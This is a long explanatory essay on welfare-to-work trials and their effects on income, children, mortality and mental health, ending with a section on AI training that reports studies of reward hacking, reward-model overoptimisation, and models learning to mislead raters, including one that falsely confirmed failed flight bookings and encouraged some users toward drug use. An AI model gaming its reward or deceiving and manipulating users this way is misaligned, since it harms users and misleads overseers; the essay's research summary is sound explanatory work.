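The trial probably shows time limits in a favourable light, because Connecticut's economy was exceptionally strong and the state extended aid to most of the non-working families who reached the limit. However, some AFDC parents moved to areas where the new rules applied, or wrongly believed that the limit applied to them, which would make the measured effects smaller.

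### Mandates with and without earnings supplements

The contrast between Jobs First and most of the NEWWS programmes fits a wider pattern. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the experiments that preceded the 1996 law and concluded that mandates alone raised earnings but left total income unchanged on average, because benefits fell. Programmes that combined a mandate with rules letting recipients keep more of their benefits when they earned raised total income, at least in the short term.

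Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project relied more directly on money, offering a temporary supplement to single parents who left welfare for full-time work. Hamilton and colleagues report that it raised employment by 7.1 percentage points and earnings by about $725 a year over three years. Over the same length of time, Jobs First raised employment by 7.8 points but earnings by only about $425 a year. Supplements can therefore increase both work and income, but the government has to pay for them and they may keep working families on the rolls for longer.

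The Minnesota Family Investment Program tested an earnings supplement that had no time limit and let parents keep more of their benefit when they took a job. Hamilton and colleagues write that programmes that raise both employment and income are likely to benefit children, while those that raise only employment typically do not. They draw on research by Pamela Morris and co-authors and on trials that include Minnesota's. They add that programmes that raised income also reduced parents' stress and domestic violence.

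In Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, all six NEWWS programmes reduced the share of mothers of young children who reported physical abuse by a partner in the fifth year, by three to six percentage points. The reductions were statistically significant in three programmes. Measured income had fallen in two of those three, so income cannot be the whole explanation. Work may have given women more confidence or reduced the time they spent with violent partners. A score based on earnings or income would miss this important benefit.

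### Effects on children

Researchers did an in-depth study of children in those same six programmes who were of preschool age when their mothers entered the trial. They compared these children with control group children on nearly 50 measures of behaviour, schooling and health, making about 300 comparisons in all. About 45 of these (15%) were statistically significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 30. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but it is hard to know which ones.

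The direction of the effects depended more on the place than on the kind of programme. Both Atlanta programmes improved children's social behaviour, for example by making them more likely to make friends and less likely to fight, but children in the programme groups also missed school or arrived late more often. In Grand Rapids and in Riverside's jobs-first programme, social behaviour got worse. The few effects on health and safety were all unfavourable.

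The clearest harm to adolescents was in school. About 4% of adolescents in Riverside's control group had repeated a grade, and both programmes there raised the rate by three to four percentage points, nearly doubling it. In Grand Rapids, both programmes raised the rate by four points, from about 8% in the control group. Riverside's education-first programme also made adolescents more likely to drop out of school. The programmes in Atlanta and Portland had few effects on adolescents, but Atlanta's jobs-first programme did reduce suspensions and expulsions.

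Grand Rapids and Riverside are also the places where measured income fell. Portland's programme increased its participants' work more than any other and had no detectable effect on adolescents, so a mother's employment does not seem to be harmful in itself. This is only weak evidence that income matters, because four places can differ in many other ways. Hamilton and colleagues mention changes in employment, income and who lived in the household as possible causes of the adolescents' difficulties.

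The Jobs First results fit the income explanation for young children, whose behaviour improved slightly. They fit it less well for adolescents, for whom effects were mixed even though their families had more income on average over the four years. When a parent goes to work, older children may lose something that extra money does not replace, but these trials cannot show what it is.

### Costs and children missing from the results

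Hamilton and colleagues have five-year results for children in only seven of the eleven NEWWS programmes. They have none for the two Columbus programmes, Detroit or Oklahoma City, so their findings cannot show whether adolescents in those four programmes did worse at school. In Portland, researchers used a limited set of child measures, without the detailed tests and teacher reports they had for young children elsewhere.

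The income figures also leave out child support, a partner's wages and pay from informal work, because they come from administrative records. A survey at the end of the fifth year covered more sources of income, and its results suggest that including them would have changed the estimated effects very little. But the survey covered only one month and fewer families.

A more serious omission is that the researchers did not subtract the costs of going to work, such as bus fares and childcare, from parents' incomes. Programme parents worked more than control parents, and in the first two years most of the programmes with survey data increased the use of childcare by parents with jobs. Subsidies covered some of the childcare costs, but a mother whose higher wages exactly replaced her lost benefits would still have been worse off by the amount she paid out of her own pocket.

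## Mental health and mortality under mandatory work programmes

Income figures also leave out health. A job can give a parent routine, companionship and money for better food, while a work requirement can add stress and the fear of losing a benefit. A programme that raises employment could therefore improve health or damage it. For two of the American trials, researchers later checked which participants had died. Death records are useful here because they are hard to manipulate to meet a target and include people who would never have answered a survey.

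### Deaths in the Florida and Connecticut trials

Florida's Family Transition Program limited cash aid to between 24 and 36 months and provided intensive job training and help finding work. Between May 1994 and October 1996, a lottery assigned welfare recipients in Escambia County to this programme or to traditional welfare. Peter Muennig, Zohn Rosen and Elizabeth Wilde later matched 3,224 of them to Social Security records covering the next 17 to 18 years.

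The programme had increased employment, and the researchers expected it to have improved health as well. Instead, they reported a death rate 16% higher in the programme group, which they estimated as nine months of life lost between the ages of 30 and 70. They suggested that the stress of losing benefits or the hazards of low-wage jobs might be responsible, but they had not measured either directly. Soon afterwards, *Unintended consequences*, a blog post on The Incidental Economist, concluded with considerable confidence that the reform had killed some recipients.

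Wilde and colleagues did the same exercise for Connecticut's Jobs First, which had raised both employment and income. They matched 4,612 participants to 15 years of death records and found 126 deaths among 2,362 people in Jobs First (5.3%) and 114 among 2,250 on AFDC (5.1%). That is about six more deaths than Jobs First would have had at the AFDC group's rate. (The paper's flow chart gives different group sizes, 2,239 and 2,373, which makes such a small gap even less secure.)

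Researchers usually report such results as a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups over time. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjusting for age, sex, schooling and a few other traits, Wilde and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.46. The result is compatible with anything from a 13% fall in the death rate to a 46% rise.

Wilde and colleagues treat the result as a hint of harm because the hazard ratio was at least slightly above 1 in all nine subgroups they examined. But the subgroups overlap and are drawn from the same 4,612 people, so they mostly repeat the overall result. Wilde and colleagues also say the study had enough participants to detect a 20% change in the death rate, but judging by their confidence interval, the hazard ratio would have had to reach about 1.30 to be statistically significant. The estimate is also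 too imprecise to support their conclusion that Jobs First is very unlikely to have reduced deaths in any group.

The comparison also weakened over time. After four years, the families in the AFDC group who were still on welfare came under the Jobs First rules too, unless they were exempt, so any harm or benefit from those rules would then have affected both groups.

### Why Florida's interval was too narrow

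The Florida researchers first published a 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.19. Connecticut's interval is about twelve times as wide on the logarithmic scale used for ratios, although Connecticut had more participants.

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on how many people died. If a trial has two equal groups and D deaths in total, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly 2/√D. For Connecticut's 240 deaths, this gives 0.129, close to the 0.132 implied by its published interval. The table applies the formula in reverse to find how many deaths each interval would require.

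| Analysis | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Implied standard error | Deaths required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, one county, as published | 1.16 | 1.14 to 1.19 | 0.011 | about 33,000 |
| Florida, two counties, as published | 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.45 | 0.070 | about 800 |
| Florida, two counties, corrected | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 | 0.140 | about 200 |
| Connecticut | 1.13 | 0.87 to 1.46 | 0.132 | about 230 |

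The first row cannot be right, because it would require about ten times as many deaths as there were people in the trial. The exact number is uncertain because the published figures are rounded, but any interval that rounds to 1.14 to 1.19 would require more than 20,000 deaths.

The error came from "clustering" the standard errors by location. Researchers cluster when people in the same place may have similar results for reasons unrelated to the programme, which means each additional person adds less information than an independent one would. The method estimates uncertainty from the variation between places, so it needs many places. With only two, the estimate depends on how much those two differ, and if they happen to have similar results, the confidence interval will be very narrow even if few people died.

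Angry Bear's *Welfare Reform Kills*, a blog post whose author had earlier accepted the Florida result with "immense confidence", reports that a reader found the problem. The reader noticed that the estimates of 16% for one county and 26% for two were too far apart to be plausible if both were as precise as the paper claimed. The researchers then published a correction. Without clustering, the interval for the two counties together runs from 0.96 to 1.66, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

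One county would not normally give a more precise estimate than two combined, so the interval around 1.16 should be at least as wide as the interval for both. That would make it roughly 0.88 to 1.53, very close to Connecticut's. Connecticut's result doesn't have this problem because Wilde and colleagues clustered by town, and the two welfare offices served 30 towns. They also got similar results without clustering.

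Florida's trial is therefore weak evidence that the programme increased deaths, and no evidence that the extra employment saved lives. Neither trial was large enough to settle the question. A trial would need about 1,600 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% increase in the death rate. At Connecticut's death rate, that means following about 31,000 people for 15 years.

### The price of a year of life

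Muennig, Caleyachetty and colleagues (2015), in *More money, fewer lives*, combined the two trials to ask whether AFDC had been worth its extra cost. They put a pooled hazard ratio into a Markov model, which moves an imaginary group of people between states, such as alive and dead, at set probabilities. Over the average recipient's working life, AFDC cost about $28,000 more than TANF and added 0.44 years of life, or about $64,000 per added year. According to The Journalist's Resource, they compared this with smoke detectors in homes, which cost $210,000 per year of life saved.

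The estimate of 0.44 years is only as reliable as the pooled hazard ratio. The usual way to pool two results is to weight each by the inverse of its squared standard error. With Florida's interval as first published, Florida would get more than 99% of the weight. With the corrected estimate for two counties, the trials count about equally, and the pooled hazard ratio is about 1.19, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.44. This suggests harm more strongly than either trial does alone, but at the low end of the interval there would be almost no effect, and AFDC's extra $28,000 would buy hardly any additional life.

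Muennig and colleagues think the harm probably fell entirely on women who could not work and lost their benefits, because work and higher earnings should be good for the others. That is plausible, but the deaths in Connecticut don't settle the question. Among the most disadvantaged participants, who had little schooling and no work experience, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.63 to 1.63). Jobs First had raised this group's employment by 79%, so many of them evidently could work. Among parents with more than two children, for whom a job is harder to manage, the ratio was 1.54, but the interval was wide (0.68 to 3.49).

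### Work-search duties for British lone parents

Surveys can detect smaller effects on mental health than on mortality, because mental health can change within months and many more people become depressed than die. Until 2008, a lone parent in the United Kingdom could claim Income Support without looking for work until her youngest child turned 16. The government then lowered the age limit in steps, to 12, 10, 7 and, in May 2012, 5. A parent whose youngest child reached the limit moved to Jobseeker's Allowance and had to look for work that fitted around school hours. She could lose the benefit for at least four weeks if she didn't comply.

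Katikireddi, Molaodi and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of restrictions to Income Support on health of lone mothers*, used these steps as a natural experiment, in which a policy change sorts people into groups much as a researcher might. Using a large national survey, they compared mothers newly subject to the duty with mothers whose children were still too young for it to apply and with mothers who already had to look for work. The outcome was a mental health score from 0 to 100, where higher is better and the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

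The method is called difference-in-differences. Among mothers with complete answers who came under the duty in 2012, the average score fell from 43.5 to 41.1, a drop of 2.4 points. Among those with younger children it fell from 46.0 to 44.7, a drop of 1.3. The difference between these two changes, 1.1 points, is a rough estimate of the effect. The main analysis also adjusted for mothers' traits and filled in missing answers statistically, with these results:

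| Mothers newly subject to the duty | Against mothers not yet covered | Against mothers already covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, youngest child about 5 or 6 | −1.39 (−4.08 to 1.29) | −2.29 (−4.57 to 0.00) |
| 2010, youngest child about 7 to 9 | −2.45 (−5.48 to 0.57) | −1.28 (−4.00 to 1.45) |
| Both groups together | −2.13 (−4.17 to −0.10) | −2.21 (−4.13 to −0.30) |

Overall, these mothers' mental health fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This drop is modest for one person, but 737,000 lone parents were on Income Support in 2008, and most would eventually face the duty. The mothers' physical health and their own ratings of their general health changed little.

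All four comparisons found effects in the same direction, which gives the result some support, but only one comes close to statistical significance. The 2012 group included only 145 newly affected mothers and the 2010 group only 146, and many had missing answers. The follow-up, typically about six months after the rule changed, was too short to show whether mothers later adjusted or found jobs that improved their health.

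The comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of any national change that affected them all equally. Another event could still look like an effect of the duty if it affected mothers of five- and six-year-olds more than the others. The comparison groups include mothers of younger children and mothers of older children, which makes this less likely.

The design cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts. Mothers moved to a new benefit, had to convince an adviser that they were looking for work, and risked a sanction. Jobcentres sanctioned 3% of lone parents on Jobseeker's Allowance in 2008–09 and 14% in 2012–13. Some mothers also took jobs, which may have helped or harmed them. The estimate combines all these effects and averages them over mothers who were never sanctioned and those who lost a month's benefit.

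### Universal Credit

Universal Credit has replaced six benefits in the United Kingdom since 2013, partly to give claimants more reason to work. It reached unemployed people first, at different times in different areas. In *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit*, Wickham, Bentley and colleagues (2020) used this staggered introduction to compare unemployed people, who were generally eligible, with other people, who mostly were not. Their data covered 52,187 people from the same national survey that Katikireddi and colleagues used.

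The outcome was distress, defined as a score above 3 on a 12-item questionnaire. About 32% of unemployed people were in distress before Universal Credit arrived in their area. Afterwards, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group (interval 1.7 to 11.4). Unemployed people's scores on the mental health measure used in the lone-parent study fell by 1.45 points (0.32 to 2.58), somewhat less than the mothers' scores had. Wickham and colleagues found no effect on whether unemployed people moved into work, although their estimate is compatible with a fairly large change in either direction.

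The reform caused distress in an estimated 64,000 additional unemployed people by the end of 2018, with an interval from 10,000 to 117,000. About 22,000 of them might meet the criteria for depression, if the questionnaire identifies depression about as accurately as it did in an earlier study of general practice.

Unemployed and employed people differ in many ways, but the gap in distress between them was steady before Universal Credit arrived, which supports the comparison. The unemployed group also changed as people found and lost jobs, which is a harder problem. As the economy recovered, people in good mental health may have found work sooner, so distress would have risen among those still unemployed even if their benefits had stayed the same. Wickham and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at people who had recently become unemployed and newly distressed, so the change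 in who was unemployed probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

It is even harder in this study than in the lone-parent one to separate the effect of the work requirement from other changes. Universal Credit brought stricter conditions, but it also moved claims online, switched to monthly payment in arrears and paid some groups less. Waiting weeks for a first payment could distress a claimant even if no adviser asked her to do anything. Other cuts in the same years, including a cap on total benefits and a reduction for tenants with spare bedrooms, could also bias the estimate if they hit unemployed people just as Universal Credit reached them.

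Wickham and colleagues report that the government's evaluation plan for Universal Credit covered only labour market outcomes and did not assess health, so it would have missed the distress. When the Department for Work and Pensions lowered the child age limit for lone parents to three in 2017, it predicted in its impact assessment that the change would have positive effects on wellbeing.

### What the reviews found

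Randomised trials avoid most of the problems of these British studies, and their results are less worrying overall. A 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Marcia Gibson and co-authors covered 12 trials of welfare-to-work programmes for lone parents, seven of them with mandatory programmes, all in the United States. According to the summary by Katikireddi and colleagues, including Gibson, the effects on physical and mental health were mostly positive but too small to matter clinically. Gains in income and employment were also small and faded over time, often because people in the control groups found work on their own. The risk of depression stayed very high in every group.

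The British results may differ partly because of timing. The British study measured mothers' health within a few months of a new requirement. A trial that measures health after several years may miss an early period of stress, and by then many control group members have jobs too. Some American programmes also let parents keep more of their benefits when they worked, which could have offset the stress. The British estimates may also be too high because the comparison groups were not quite comparable.

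Research on the 1996 welfare law itself is less consistent. Marianne Bitler and Hilary Hoynes reviewed it in 2008 and concluded that the reforms reduced health insurance coverage but had "small and often insignificant impacts" on health care use and health, as quoted in *Welfare reform took people off the rolls* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2013). Katikireddi and colleagues cite later, non-randomised studies with longer follow-up that found small but consistently negative effects on depressive symptoms, health behaviours and self-reported health.

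In *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, Nicolaou, Shields-Zeeman and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies of how changes in people's social circumstances affect depression and distress. They conclude that policies promoting paid employment can reduce the risk of depression, and that cutting entitlement to benefits raises it, particularly when people are also required to find work. However, one study in the review, of 3,545 American mothers, found that TANF had no significant effect on depression.

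These two findings are compatible because a work requirement applies to everyone in a programme but changes the employment of only a few. Jobs First, for example, raised employment by about seven percentage points. If having a job improves a person's mental health score by 5 points, and living under a requirement and a time limit lowers it by 1 point, then for every 100 parents, the seven extra workers gain 35 points in total but the group loses 100, so the average falls by 0.65. Each extra worker would have to gain more than 14 points, well over one standard deviation, for the average to rise. These effect sizes are invented, but they show how a programme could worsen average mental health even if work itself improves it.

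Interviews with participants support the idea that the requirement itself does harm. A 2016 review by Campbell and co-authors, which Katikireddi and colleagues also summarise, covered qualitative studies of lone parents in five countries, including the United States and the UK. Parents described depression, anxiety, stress and fatigue, which they blamed on the difficulty of meeting work requirements while raising children alone. They also reported losing control over their lives and facing conflicting demands, as when an adviser's appointment clashes with a school pick-up. The jobs they found were often short-term and badly paid. Some parents who were sanctioned went short of food.

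Such accounts are good evidence of how a requirement can cause distress, but they don't reliably show how often it does. Lone parents outside these programmes also have high rates of depression, and an interviewee cannot know how she would have felt without the requirement.

### Programmes that improved wellbeing

Help with finding work does not have to make people unhappy. The JOBS Program, which psychologists at the University of Michigan developed in the 1980s, is a short job-search course that also tries to build participants' confidence. *Results from a Nationwide Evaluation Study of Labor Market-Integrative Health Promotion* (Hollederer and Jahn, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a German version. The course took about 20 hours over one or two weeks, in groups of 8 to 15. Participants practised interviews, sometimes playing the employer, and planned how they would respond to a rejection.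 One of the two trainers had to have been unemployed.

Taking part was voluntary. The trial began with 94 people, who had been out of work for more than six years on average, and used a lottery to offer half of them the course at once and the rest a place later. Within four weeks of the course, those who had been offered it scored 14.5 points higher on a wellbeing index than the others, after adjustment for their starting scores. They also reported better general health and more satisfaction with their lives. Their expectations of finding a job improved too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

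The gain in wellbeing is large, but the trial gives only a rough idea of its size. Only 65 people completed the second interview. The course group started with higher wellbeing, 50.5 against 43.4. The analysis adjusted for this, but a gap that large shows how uneven such small groups can be. Everyone knew who had taken the course, and people still waiting for a place may have rated their lives lower out of disappointment. Four weeks is also too soon to know whether the improvement lasted. Trials of the programme in the United States, Finland and several other countries also had positive results for mental health, employment or both, which makes the German finding more believable.

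Making work pay more may also help. Nicolaou and colleagues include two studies of the UK's first national minimum wage, introduced in 1999. One found that distress fell among workers whose pay rose, and the other found no change. In the United States, the 1990 expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit reduced depression among married mothers only. Higher pay therefore seems a less reliable way to help single mothers, the group that most of the welfare-to-work programmes served.

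The clearest difference between the JOBS course and the British reforms is that people could refuse the course without losing money. Hollederer and Jahn describe the psychologist David Fryer's theory that unemployment damages mental health mainly because a lack of money stops people from running their own lives. On that theory, a course that makes people more capable of finding work should improve their mental health, and a threat to cut their income should harm it, even if both lead to the same number of job applications. The lone parents' complaints about losing control fit this theory well.

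But the programmes differ in more than whether attendance is compulsory. The JOBS course offered small groups, trained leaders and a lot of encouragement, while a claimant under the British rules might get little more than an adviser checking her applications. People who volunteer for a course are also more likely to enjoy it than people who have to attend. To separate the effect of compulsion from that of the quality of the help, a trial would have to use the same course for everyone and randomly choose who could decline it.

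## Training AI systems on approval and on passed tests

In AI training, the score determines which of a system's behaviours become more common, whereas a caseworker who dislikes a target can ignore it and accept a poor score. Developers of language models get training scores mainly from human approval and automatic checks.

### The two training loops

In RLHF, developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate good example responses. They then fit the reward model, which scores responses, to people's choices between pairs of responses. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the language model answers new prompts over many rounds of training, each of which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

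The reward arrives as soon as the model finishes an answer, so it leaves out everything that happens afterwards, such as whether a user who followed some tax advice was fined. It also leaves out whatever the raters couldn't check. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to position itself between the object and the camera, so the reward model scored it wrongly.

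Training on automatic checks (verifiable rewards) needs no raters:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable result, such as a function to write.
2. Run its program on a set of test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.
3. Give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model so that programs like those that passed become more likely. Repeat.

A confident tone has no effect on this reward. But, as with the delivery-charge repair, the reward doesn't measure how the code handles untested inputs or how readable it is. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 90% chance of passing two randomly chosen tests, and still has a 21% chance of passing thirty.

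### Optimising a reward model too far

A bad answer can earn a high approval reward because the reward model mispredicts the raters, or because the raters themselves are wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the first case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

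The researchers used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the optimised model's responses. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

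The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and β how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values.

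| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the first ten samples bring 72% of the possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses about 7% of that gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is 4.48 if α = 1 and β = 0.4. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n before the gold score peaked, and its peak was higher.

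Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the answer with the highest proxy score was about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. So the gold scores were sometimes wrong too, and real quality may have peaked earlier than the gold curves suggest.

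Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. If the two variances are equal, quality rises by an average of half a point for each extra point of proxy score. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change as the model's answers move away from the kind the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

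Larger reward models reduced β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If the reinforcement learning curve stayed the same after each update of the reward model, splitting a run into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

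### What later experiments found

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but later work has found similar patterns. Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Discouraging long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

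A developer also needs to know how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The largest gain in true reward is then roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

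By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80%. The growth was therefore clearly slow, but its exact shape is uncertain. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a language model against the proxies.

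### When a proxy counts as hackable

These curves show how far a proxy can go wrong, but a developer would also like to know in advance which proxies are safe. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

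The earlier job centres, A and B, fit this definition, since placements rank A first and impact ranks B first.

Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

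Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both scores, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

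Almost every useful proxy is hackable by that standard. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it counts any possible reversal, even one that training would never reach.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how designers choose rewards. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

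In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting on the ramps never got on.

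### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Blocking an on-ramp is something human drivers hardly ever do, which suggests a remedy. Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward when the system behaves in ways that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are measured from the base policy in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The last term, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the base policy's. If r = 0.6, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.17. With the same r and proxy gain but χ² = 4, the formula allows a loss of more than a standard deviation.

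RLHF already uses a penalty based on KL divergence. The χ² version penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If a model used to give a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times and now gives it once in a hundred, that answer adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to the χ² divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the χ² penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a penalty on actions alone would be small for a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step, even though the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent.

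The table shows the true reward in four tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
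| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty left performance on every task worse than at the start. With the χ² penalty, optimising the same proxies achieved more than 80% of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage that some restrictions cause, an omission the penalty can't correct.

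For the chatbot, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, and the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on the "true" reward, because that was itself a reward model that enough optimisation could exploit. The figures are also for the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

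Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty only stopped the optimisation early, without improving the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. That is compatible with the chatbot result, because stopping early helps when optimisation would otherwise continue well past the gold score's peak.

### Answers that persuade without being right

A perfect prediction of raters' preferences would still be a poor reward if raters approve of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes raters approve of wrong answers more often. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Paid evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

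Training made evaluators more likely to approve the models' work in all three set-ups, but the share of correct work barely rose. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
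|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found major flaws. The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could judge whether an argument was plausible but not whether the answer was correct. The language model received such a short extract that in 86% to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer.

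Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was a large part of the problem. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators have limited information too, although the paper doesn't mention this. Either way, the experiment shows what can happen when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not how often ordinary RLHF has that problem.

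### Optimising for users' approval

Ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down report whether they liked an answer, without the instructions or the incentive to be accurate that paid raters have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

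In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a poor rating if the model reports it. During training, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded. It also tried to talk some users out of the trip. The reward came during the conversation, whereas a rating collected at the airport would have penalised the false confirmation.

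In another scenario, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users). Safety training had little effect on the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

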